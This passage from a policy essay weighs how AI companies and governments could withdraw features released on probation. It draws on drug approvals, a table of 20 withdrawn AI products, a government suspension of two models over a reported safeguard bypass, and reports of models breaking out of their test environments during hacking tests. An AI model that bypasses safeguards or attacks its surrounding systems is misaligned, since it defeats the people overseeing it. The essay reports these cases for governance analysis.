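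Blenrep, a drug for multiple myeloma, shows why confirmatory evidence has to go beyond the surrogate. European regulators approved it in August 2020 after tumours responded in 32% of 97 patients. The confirmatory trial compared it with an existing treatment. Josephson (2024) reports that the response rate was as good as before, but patients on Blenrep did no better on survival or the time before their cancer grew. If the company had only had to repeat its original result, Blenrep would have passed. Its conditional approval ended in December 2023. New trials later supported its return in combination with other drugs.

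A company can also contest a European withdrawal in court. Ocaliva, a liver drug, received conditional approval in 2016, and regulators recommended revoking it in June 2024. Its seller won a temporary suspension in September, and the revocation took effect only in late November, according to BioWorld's *PBC therapy Ocaliva gets conditional nod revoked in Europe*.

Japan's scheme, which began in 2014, was part of a policy for economic growth. One of its first products was HeartSheet, thin sheets that a laboratory grows from a patient's thigh muscle and surgeons lay on the failing heart. The evidence came from seven patients. The heart's pumping was unchanged in five and worse in two. Japan still approved HeartSheet for five years in September 2015. Each treatment cost about $99,000, which the national health insurance covered.

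The maker, Terumo, had to provide data on at least 60 treated patients and 120 others. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that the company had recruited fewer than ten halfway through the five years. The government extended the approval by three years. The final analysis compared 49 treated patients with 102 who received ordinary care. After adjustment for differences such as age, the treated patients died of heart disease at 1.9 times the rate of the others, according to the *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2024) from PMDA, Japan's drug and device agency. The plausible range was 0.8 to 4.4, so the study couldn't show that HeartSheet was harmful, but it gave no sign of a benefit.

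The treatment looked much better when judged by symptoms. After a year, about 26% of the treated patients still had marked or severe limitations, compared with 65% of the others. But nobody had assigned patients to the groups at random, and everyone knew who had had the operation. A regulator that relied on symptoms might have kept HeartSheet, but a government committee rejected it on July 19, 2024, and Terumo stopped selling it the next day. The eight years had run out in September 2023, but Terumo had applied for full approval just in time, which kept HeartSheet on sale for another ten months.

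Japan has kept the scheme, but its terms are becoming less generous. In February 2026 a committee backed time-limited approval for RiHEART, another heart-cell sheet, according to PMDA's *Report on the Deliberation Results*. In November 2025 government advisers backed halving the profit element in the prices of such products, according to Jiho's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet*. Keeping prices lower until the evidence arrives gives a company a reason to finish its study.

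Germany's scheme is the closest to a trial of software. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps, for example for depression or back pain, at the public insurers' expense. A maker without enough evidence can get a provisional listing, which gives it 12 months, extendable to 24, to show that the app improves care. It can get only one such listing, and after a refusal it must wait a year before reapplying, according to *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context*.

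By July 2024, 24 apps had moved from provisional to permanent listing, and the regulator had removed eight in all. Extensions became normal, as most of the 24 needed well over a year and a third took the full two years. By July 2025, the number of removals had risen to 14, according to *Problems and Barriers Regarding the Admission, Financing, and Service Provision*. Many more apps were never listed, because the regulator rejected 25 applications and makers withdrew 124. The German record suggests that software makers can produce evidence against a deadline, but that a year is often too short, even for an app with a single medical purpose.

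### What carries over to AI features

Unlike a drug company, an AI company can switch a feature off within minutes and see how people use it without waiting for hospital reports. A company with millions of users could also enrol more people in a study in an afternoon than Terumo did in eight years. But immediate withdrawal would have removed only the last part of Makena's delay. Most of the delay came from waiting for a good study, and AI companies have three problems with studies that drug companies mostly don't.

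People rarely agree on which outcome an AI feature should improve. Everyone accepts that a heart treatment should prevent deaths, but the goal of a memory feature could be to save time, give better advice or make the assistant pleasant to use. Return visits and thumbs-up ratings are surrogates, and the GPT-4o update in April 2025 did well on both. Before launch, a company should choose one main benefit and one main harm to measure, and state how large a difference in each would count. Otherwise it may end up in a dispute like the one over Avastin, in which each side could cite a result that supported its position.

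Companies also rarely keep a control group for long. In the invented memory trial, a waiting group of randomly chosen volunteers could serve as one. Suppose the main harm is unhealthy dependence on the assistant, which 2% of users would report anyway, and the company wants to know whether memory raises this to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each group needs about

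7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people, which is about 3,800 here. The trial's first 1,000 users are too few. If 500 people had memory and 500 didn't, the company could reliably detect only a rise to more than 5%. The 100,000 users who join on March 31 are plenty, but they will have had memory for only 60 days by the end.

Users will know whether they have the memory feature, just as HeartSheet's patients knew they had had surgery. Their opinions are therefore weaker evidence than results that don't depend on opinion, such as whether reviewers who can't tell which group a conversation came from find more errors in one group's conversations. Some people in the waiting group may also use a rival assistant that has memory, which would make the feature's effect look smaller than it is.

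The third problem is that software changes during the trial. A pill's ingredients stay the same throughout a study, but a company might replace an assistant's model twice in 90 days. If it gives both groups every new model at the same time, memory remains the only difference between them. A major change to memory itself is harder to handle, because the earlier results describe a version that no longer exists. German makers must notify the regulator of significant changes to a listed app. An AI company could publish a similar rule, under which small repairs don't affect the trial but a new way of collecting or using notes restarts the 90 days.

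The American reform is a reason to set up the waiting group before launch, because creating one later would mean taking the feature away from people, which is much harder. The FDA also advises against accelerated approval if a confirmatory trial would be infeasible. If a product team can't describe a study that would show whether its feature works, the company should be equally reluctant to release it on probation.

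The case for early access is weaker for most AI features than for cancer drugs. A patient with advanced melanoma may not live to see the end of a three-year trial, but someone without a memory feature can keep retyping the same instructions during a three-month study. The case is stronger for a tool that describes a blind person's surroundings, or one that helps a hospital find security flaws before attackers do. A company has good reason to release such tools early on limited evidence, provided the study has already begun.

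## Deciding who can order a withdrawal

In the invented memory trial, the head of the safety team can remove memory without the product team's agreement. A company could give that right to several other people or bodies, and its choice largely determines h, the chance that somebody acts on a warning. AI companies have promised little about who can withdraw a released product. In June 2026, the US government forced a withdrawal that no company had planned for.

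### Six possible holders

| Holder | Information | Speed | Independence | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Best, since it sees faults first | Minutes | None | To keep the feature |
| Safety team | Good, if it can see the records itself | Minutes to hours | Partial, because it has the same employer | To prevent harm, without making enemies at work |
| Board | Mostly what executives report | Days to weeks | Partial | To protect the company's value and reputation |
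| Outside panel | Whatever its contract lets it see | Hours to weeks | Good, if the company can't dismiss it | To protect its own reputation |
| Customer, by contract | Good on its own use, poor otherwise | Minutes, for its own accounts | Good | To protect its own business |
| Regulator | Poor, unless the law compels disclosure | Hours to years | Good, though open to political pressure | To avoid blame for visible harm |

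The product team should always be able to withdraw its own feature, but it shouldn't be the only team that can. A safety team can act almost as fast if it has the authority. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers sensed that something was wrong, but they had no power to stop the launch.

Boards have more authority but often know less about the company's products. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Pressure can also force a board to reverse a decision it had the formal power to make. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that withdrew a popular feature could face similar pressure from staff and investors, although the OpenAI dispute wasn't about withdrawing a product.

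OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, now has a clearer right to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment to this during OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. It is less clear whether the right covers a feature that people already use.

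An outside panel can be more independent, but few panels can give orders. A drug trial's monitoring committee can usually only recommend stopping the trial. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but Meta can reject its advice on policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have "employee-like access". He proposes a law under which such evaluators would independently assess a company's safety practices, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. They would know far more than most panels, but would still need a separate right to order a withdrawal.

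Some customers can protect themselves by contract, but this rarely protects anyone else. A hospital could negotiate a clause requiring the company to report any leak within a day and to remove the memory feature from the hospital's accounts on request. Ordinary subscribers can't negotiate such terms, and the hospital has little reason to do it for them.

### What safety frameworks promise

A company's safety framework is the natural place for a right to withdraw features. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%.

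The frameworks were vague about the decisions that matter most for withdrawal. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position resembling an executive risk officer. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best practices would have scored 75%, so companies could improve a great deal without new science. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

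These frameworks also cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, so a leaked diagnosis would not trigger any of them. They mostly govern training and the decision to launch. Where they mention withdrawal, they tend to leave it optional. Under xAI's August 2025 framework, for example, the company may temporarily shut down a system if running it would make a catastrophe much more likely.

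Anthropic once had a firmer rule for models that turned out to need stronger safeguards than it could immediately provide, set out in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could first approve interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for one subject. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model", replace it with a less capable one, and restore the original only once the stronger safeguards were in place.

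Anthropic introduced this rule in October 2024, and it lasted about 16 months. It had a trigger, a required action, a fallback and a condition for return, so it was closer to a withdrawal criterion than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's product terms. But Anthropic itself judged whether the trigger had been met, and it expected to need the rule rarely.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model could meet it. The model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop ways to exploit them, all without human help, or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. For a model at this level, the April 2025 version required OpenAI to "halt further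 development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It did this partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models, during tests of their hacking skills, had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

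OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and announced that it would release Astra soon.

Whether OpenAI kept its rule is debatable. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing model development at this threshold, and OpenAI paused only some of it. But the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it had done so for the work it let continue. Both readings are reasonable, and OpenAI alone decided between them. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of the delay voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

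OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There are good reasons to update a rule that old, but August 2026 was also the first time it was burdensome to follow.

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that Astra's safeguards were strong enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In tests that tried to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitoring that could stop a suspicious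 task, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. It also wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

These are large improvements over the earlier model. But OpenAI ran the tests itself and hadn't published a pass mark beforehand. At 91.5%, about one harmful request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, leaving the other safeguards to catch it. In its September announcement, OpenAI didn't specify any result that would lead it to withdraw Astra after release.

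OpenAI has a better rule for its internal work. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule names the people responsible, sets a deadline and makes stopping the default. It would work as well for a released feature, though the teams would need longer than 30 minutes to investigate a complaint about memory.

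### Promises that the company can change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on February 24 and removed both the de-deployment rule and the general promise to pause. Anthropic's reason was that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. It argued that if one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

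Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk, and it has yet to match them. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

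A promise like the old one is weak because the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient. If withdrawing a feature would cost $50 million in lost sales, and weakening the policy first would cost $20 million through bad publicity, the company would save $30 million by weakening the policy. The promise makes a difference only if abandoning it costs more than keeping it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. Anthropic has issued four more versions since February, the latest effective July 8.

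Critics saw the February change as proof of this weakness. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth much.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They point out that an escape clause in a footnote to the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. If competitors had moved ahead, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or used the clause and argued that it was adding little to the risk. A rigid threshold also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached it. Williams and Freund prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company wouldn't keep, but they worry that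 other companies will weaken their policies too, without adopting the public risk reports that Anthropic added.

Competition is a poor excuse for refusing to publish withdrawal criteria for a product feature. A company that withdraws a memory feature for a month may lose some subscribers, but it can carry on with its research and its next model. The competition argument is much stronger for training frontier models, where a long pause could change which company leads.

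The current policy, version 3.4, is slightly more favorable to pausing. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment to make its models safer, even when its formal commitments don't require it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a risk report. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate.

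In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead. Quartz (2026) reported the company's view that a credible slowdown needs several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

On November 30, Anthropic announced three measures of its own. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could catch up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more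 capable.

Amodei attributed the training delay to a higher standard of safety, not to any incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors don't always punish caution.

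These three measures support Anthropic's claim that a company can slow down without a binding promise. They also show that a company can manage a short pause alone, which weakens the case for abandoning every unilateral commitment. None of them removes anything from users, though. Anthropic hasn't published a measurable condition for ending the release pause, so outsiders will have to trust its judgement about when the safeguards are good enough.

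### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the June 2026 case, the government made the decision. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defence. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on the safeguards. The US and British governments had helped test them.

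At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. It didn't order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

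The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the decision a misunderstanding. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the bypass, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had never claimed that its safeguards were impossible to bypass, and it argued that applying this standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

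Anthropic later tested the finding on other models. Several weaker ones, including rivals' models, could identify the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed routine defensive work that Fable 5's cautious filters would normally have blocked, but had not given access to any of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

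The government gave its fullest account in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, appeared before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. Other departments had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said this kind of letter didn't need their review.

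Members of both parties were unhappy with the process. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly arrived in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to all of them. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation didn't necessarily mean more security.

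Other motives may have played a part. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. If so, the government tried persuasion before compulsion. But Anthropic and the administration had already clashed over military use of its models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a much broader aim than fixing a bypass. Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares.

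The models returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations (more than 100, according to Bove). For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious bypasses quickly.

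The public evidence favours Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, because Anthropic published comparisons with named models and the government published nothing similar. But Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake, and officials may have known things they couldn't reveal. By Anthropic's account, the government's centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide suspension.

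### What published criteria would have changed

Suppose the government and Anthropic had agreed in May that a bypass would trigger withdrawal only if it gave attackers abilities that no other public model offered. On Anthropic's evidence, Fable 5 would have stayed available. An official who disagreed would have had to explain which comparison was wrong. Anthropic's later severity scale for jailbreaks uses a similar test.

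A stricter criterion could have been any bypass that produces working attack code. Fable 5 would have met it, but so would every other model in Anthropic's comparison. The government would then have had to either suspend much of the market or admit that the criterion was too strict, ideally before the launch.

Criteria would also have specified the response. The final repair blocked one type of request and sent it to an older model. Anthropic could probably have made a cruder repair within hours, such as sending all security-related requests to the older model until the new classifier was ready. Hundreds of millions of people could have kept using Fable 5 to write letters and plan holidays. But the order restricted who could use the model, not what they could do with it, so Anthropic didn't have that option.

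Published criteria wouldn't have bound the government, which could still have acted on national security grounds. A law could let the government issue emergency orders within hours but require it to justify them soon afterwards. For instance, an order might lapse after 14 days unless officials gave written reasons to a judge, who could read secret evidence in private.

### Legal powers in force

The European Union has the clearest legal power. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also demand documents and test the model, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to serious risks. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules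 since August 2, 2026.

The power covers whole models, so it fits a case like Fable 5 better than a memory feature that runs on an otherwise harmless model. Under separate rules, authorities can order the withdrawal of an AI system (the finished product) if it breaks the Act or endangers people. The Commission may hold talks with a model's provider before making a request, so the process could take months unless both sides want to move quickly.

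The United States has no general law for withdrawing AI products. Export controls are fast, but they are meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to protect users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June letter an escalation in their use and advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the scheme. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

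The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive products. In December 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. But Rite Aid had used the technology from 2012 to 2020, so the ban came about three years after it stopped. A regulator that works this slowly can't end a 90-day trial, though it can prevent a feature's return.

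California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine is up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, which is 81,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. A developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily break the law. New York's similar RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027.

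### Cruise and TikTok Lite

California withdrew an autonomous product much faster because the company needed a permit to operate it. In August 2023 the state let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

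On October 24 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging.

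The regulator took 22 days to act and lacked the facts for much of that time. Its suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the regulator before it could return. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors abandoned the robotaxi business in December 2024. In a feature trial, too, whoever can order a withdrawal needs direct access to the records, because the company may leave out the worst part of an incident, even unintentionally. Withholding evidence should be grounds for withdrawal on its own.

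The TikTok case was about keeping a feature from coming back. In April 2024 TikTok launched Lite, a smaller version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. On April 22 the European Commission opened a case because TikTok had launched the rewards programme without assessing its risks, including addiction among children. The Commission also threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok paused the rewards two days later.

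In August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made TikTok's promises legally binding. TikTok had to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently and could not launch another that got around the commitment. It could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. TikTok gave up little, since the programme was only weeks old and ran in two countries. That is a good reason to settle such questions during a trial, before a company has much to lose.

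Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, TikTok's promise can't be changed unilaterally by the company that made it. Similarly, when a provider offers to reduce the systemic risks its model poses, the AI Act lets the Commission make that offer binding. A company that wanted users to trust its withdrawal criteria could do something similar by promising customers in its contracts that it won't loosen the criteria during a trial and will refund them if it does.

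### Sharing the right

No single holder has good information, speed, independence and incentives, but a company can share the right to withdraw a feature among several. Suppose three people would each independently act on 30% of real warnings. If any one of them can order a withdrawal, the feature will be withdrawn after 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, of those warnings. If all three have to agree, the figure falls to 0.3³, or about 3%.

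In the earlier example of a feature whose failure costs 50, a 5% trial is worth −2.1 + 5.2h. With one such holder, it is worth about −0.5, so the company shouldn't run it. With three who can each act alone, it is worth about 1.3. But if all three report to the same executive and fear the same reaction, they will tend to stay silent together and most of the benefit of having three disappears, so at least one should work outside the company.

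Sharing the right this way also causes more false alarms. If each holder would wrongly suspend a sound feature in 5% of trials, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension is about 14%. A company can tolerate that if suspensions are short and reversible, so it makes sense to let one person suspend a feature but require more than one to restore it.

For the memory trial, the rules could be:

1. **Required withdrawal.** If reviewers confirm that memory has met a withdrawal criterion, the head of safety must withdraw it within an hour. A named deputy acts if the head of safety can't be reached.
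2. **Suspension.** The product lead, the head of safety and an outside reviewer can each suspend memory for up to 14 days, for any safety reason, without anyone's agreement.
3. **Restoration.** After a suspension, memory returns only if the head of safety and the outside reviewer both agree and publish their reasons. If they haven't agreed after 14 days, the trial ends.
4. **Access.** All three can see incident records and sampled conversations directly, within the limits of users' consent.
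5. **Protection.** The company can't dismiss or penalise anyone for a suspension made in good faith, and it pays the outside reviewer in full before the trial starts.
6. **Overruling.** Neither the chief executive nor the board can cancel a suspension or a required withdrawal. The board can withdraw memory itself at any time.

Of the rules, executives are most likely to resist the sixth, because it takes a commercial decision away from them. But the most they can lose under it is a feature that users have had for less than 90 days.

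## Checking whether companies withdraw features

By December 2026 no leading AI company was known to have run a probationary release, so nobody can check how often companies keep a promise to withdraw a feature that fails its probation. The nearest evidence is what they did when an ordinary release went wrong. They have withdrawn plenty of features, many within days. But none of the well-documented withdrawals was based on a published criterion, and most came after a public outcry.

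### Twenty withdrawals

The table covers 20 cases from large technology companies and leading AI developers. A case qualifies if the public or ordinary subscribers could already use the feature or model, someone then removed it or sharply restricted it for a large group of them, and the reason is known. Rolled-back updates count, but retirements scheduled well in advance and products held back before launch do not.

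"Days live" counts the days from release to the first big restriction. The last column gives the first outcome, so GPT-4o counts as returned even though OpenAI retired it six months later.

| Feature or model | Released | Days live | Trigger | Who decided | Criterion published beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Twitter chatbot | March 2016 | Under 1 | Racist posts, after users goaded it | Microsoft | No | Gone |
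| Galactica, a science model | November 2022 | 3 | False text that sounded scientific | Meta | No | Gone |
| Long conversations with Bing chat | February 2023 | 10 | Hostile and bizarre replies | Microsoft | No | Returned changed |
| ChatGPT in Italy | November 2022 | 121 | Privacy order | Italy's data protection authority | No | Returned changed |
| ChatGPT browsing | May 2023 | About 50 | Showing the full text of pages against their owners' wishes | OpenAI | No | Returned changed |
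| OpenAI's detector of AI-written text | January 2023 | 170 | Low accuracy | OpenAI | No | Gone |
| Gemini images of people | February 2024 | 21 | Historically false images, such as Black Nazi soldiers | Google | No | Returned changed |
| ChatGPT's "Sky" voice | September 2023 | About 240 | Complaint that it sounded like Scarlett Johansson | OpenAI | No | Gone |
| Apple's summaries of news alerts | October 2024 | 91 | False headlines under news outlets' names | Apple | No | Returned changed |
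| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | 4 | Sycophancy | OpenAI | No | Gone |
| New instructions for Grok | July 2025 | Under 1 | Antisemitic posts | xAI | No | Gone |
| Searchable ChatGPT conversations | 2025 | Unclear | Personal chats in Google results | OpenAI | No | Gone |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | May 2024 | 451 | Replacement by GPT-5 | OpenAI | No | Returned unchanged |
| Update to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 2 | Worse answers | Anthropic | No | Gone |
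| ChatGPT's model router, on the two cheapest plans | August 2025 | 126 | Cost and speed | OpenAI | No | Gone |
| Grok image editing on X | December 2025 | About 20 | Sexualised images of real people | xAI | No | Returned changed |
| Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research | June 2026 | 1 | Protests from researchers | Anthropic | No | Returned changed |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 3 | Reported bypass of safeguards | US government | No | Returned changed |
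| Images based on tagged Instagram accounts | July 2026 | 3 | Privacy complaints | Meta | No | Gone |
| Image generation in Google Earth | July 2026 | 1 | Fake satellite images | Google | No | Return promised |

The features lasted a median of ten days, excluding the searchable conversations, whose launch date is unclear. Nine of the 19 were gone within four days, and 13 would have ended within a 90-day trial. These figures make companies look faster to withdraw features than they are, because the table includes only withdrawn features, not those still running with serious faults.

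Thirteen of the 20 withdrawals followed public criticism from users, researchers, journalists or the people affected. Two followed an order from a public authority. In the other five, the company had its own reasons, such as cost or a technical fault. OpenAI's detector of AI-written text comes closest to a product withdrawn because of the company's own measurements. But OpenAI had reported at launch that the detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and it kept the detector online for 170 days.

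Ten of the 20 never came back, though three of those were updates that the company replaced with the previous version. Eight returned in a changed form. The repairs took from a few hours to about eight months, and companies were poor at predicting how long they would need. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to have Gemini's images of people back within a couple of weeks, but they took six months. OpenAI described the Sky voice as "paused", but it never returned.

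No company is known to have published a withdrawal criterion for any of the 20, so such criteria are untested. Companies do withdraw bad features without them, but the Apple case suggests that a criterion could lead to earlier withdrawal. In December 2024 the BBC complained that an Apple summary, shown under the BBC's name, had falsely announced that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple first planned a label explaining that AI had written the summaries, then removed the summaries for everyone about six weeks after the complaint. If Apple had promised to stop after one confirmed false headline of that kind, the feature would have ended in December.

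None of the 20 cases involved memory or a long-running agent. These features may have done less damage so far, or perhaps their faults are harder to see. Most of the faults in the table produced something that anyone could screenshot and post, whereas a wrong note in an assistant's memory appears in one person's private chat, and an agent's mistake may go unnoticed in a company's accounts for months. These less visible faults most need a withdrawal criterion, because public outcry is unlikely to make a company withdraw the feature.

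### Three withdrawals in detail

Meta quickly removed an Instagram feature that it had launched with its image generator, Muse Image, on July 7, 2026. The feature let people mention a public Instagram account to get AI pictures based on its photos. Instagram's *New Effects in Stories from Meta AI* (2026) suggested using it for birthday cards and playful edits between friends. But anyone who knew a stranger's username could make pictures with that person's face, without their permission or knowledge, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026). Meta had turned the feature on for every public account, and owners had to find the setting to turn it off.

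SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, urged people to opt out and said anything less than a clear opt-in was unacceptable, Marketing-Interactive reported. Meta dropped the feature that Friday, three days after launch, saying it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). Few withdrawals would be easier, since nobody had built anything on the feature and Meta kept the rest of Muse Image, which it went on expanding.

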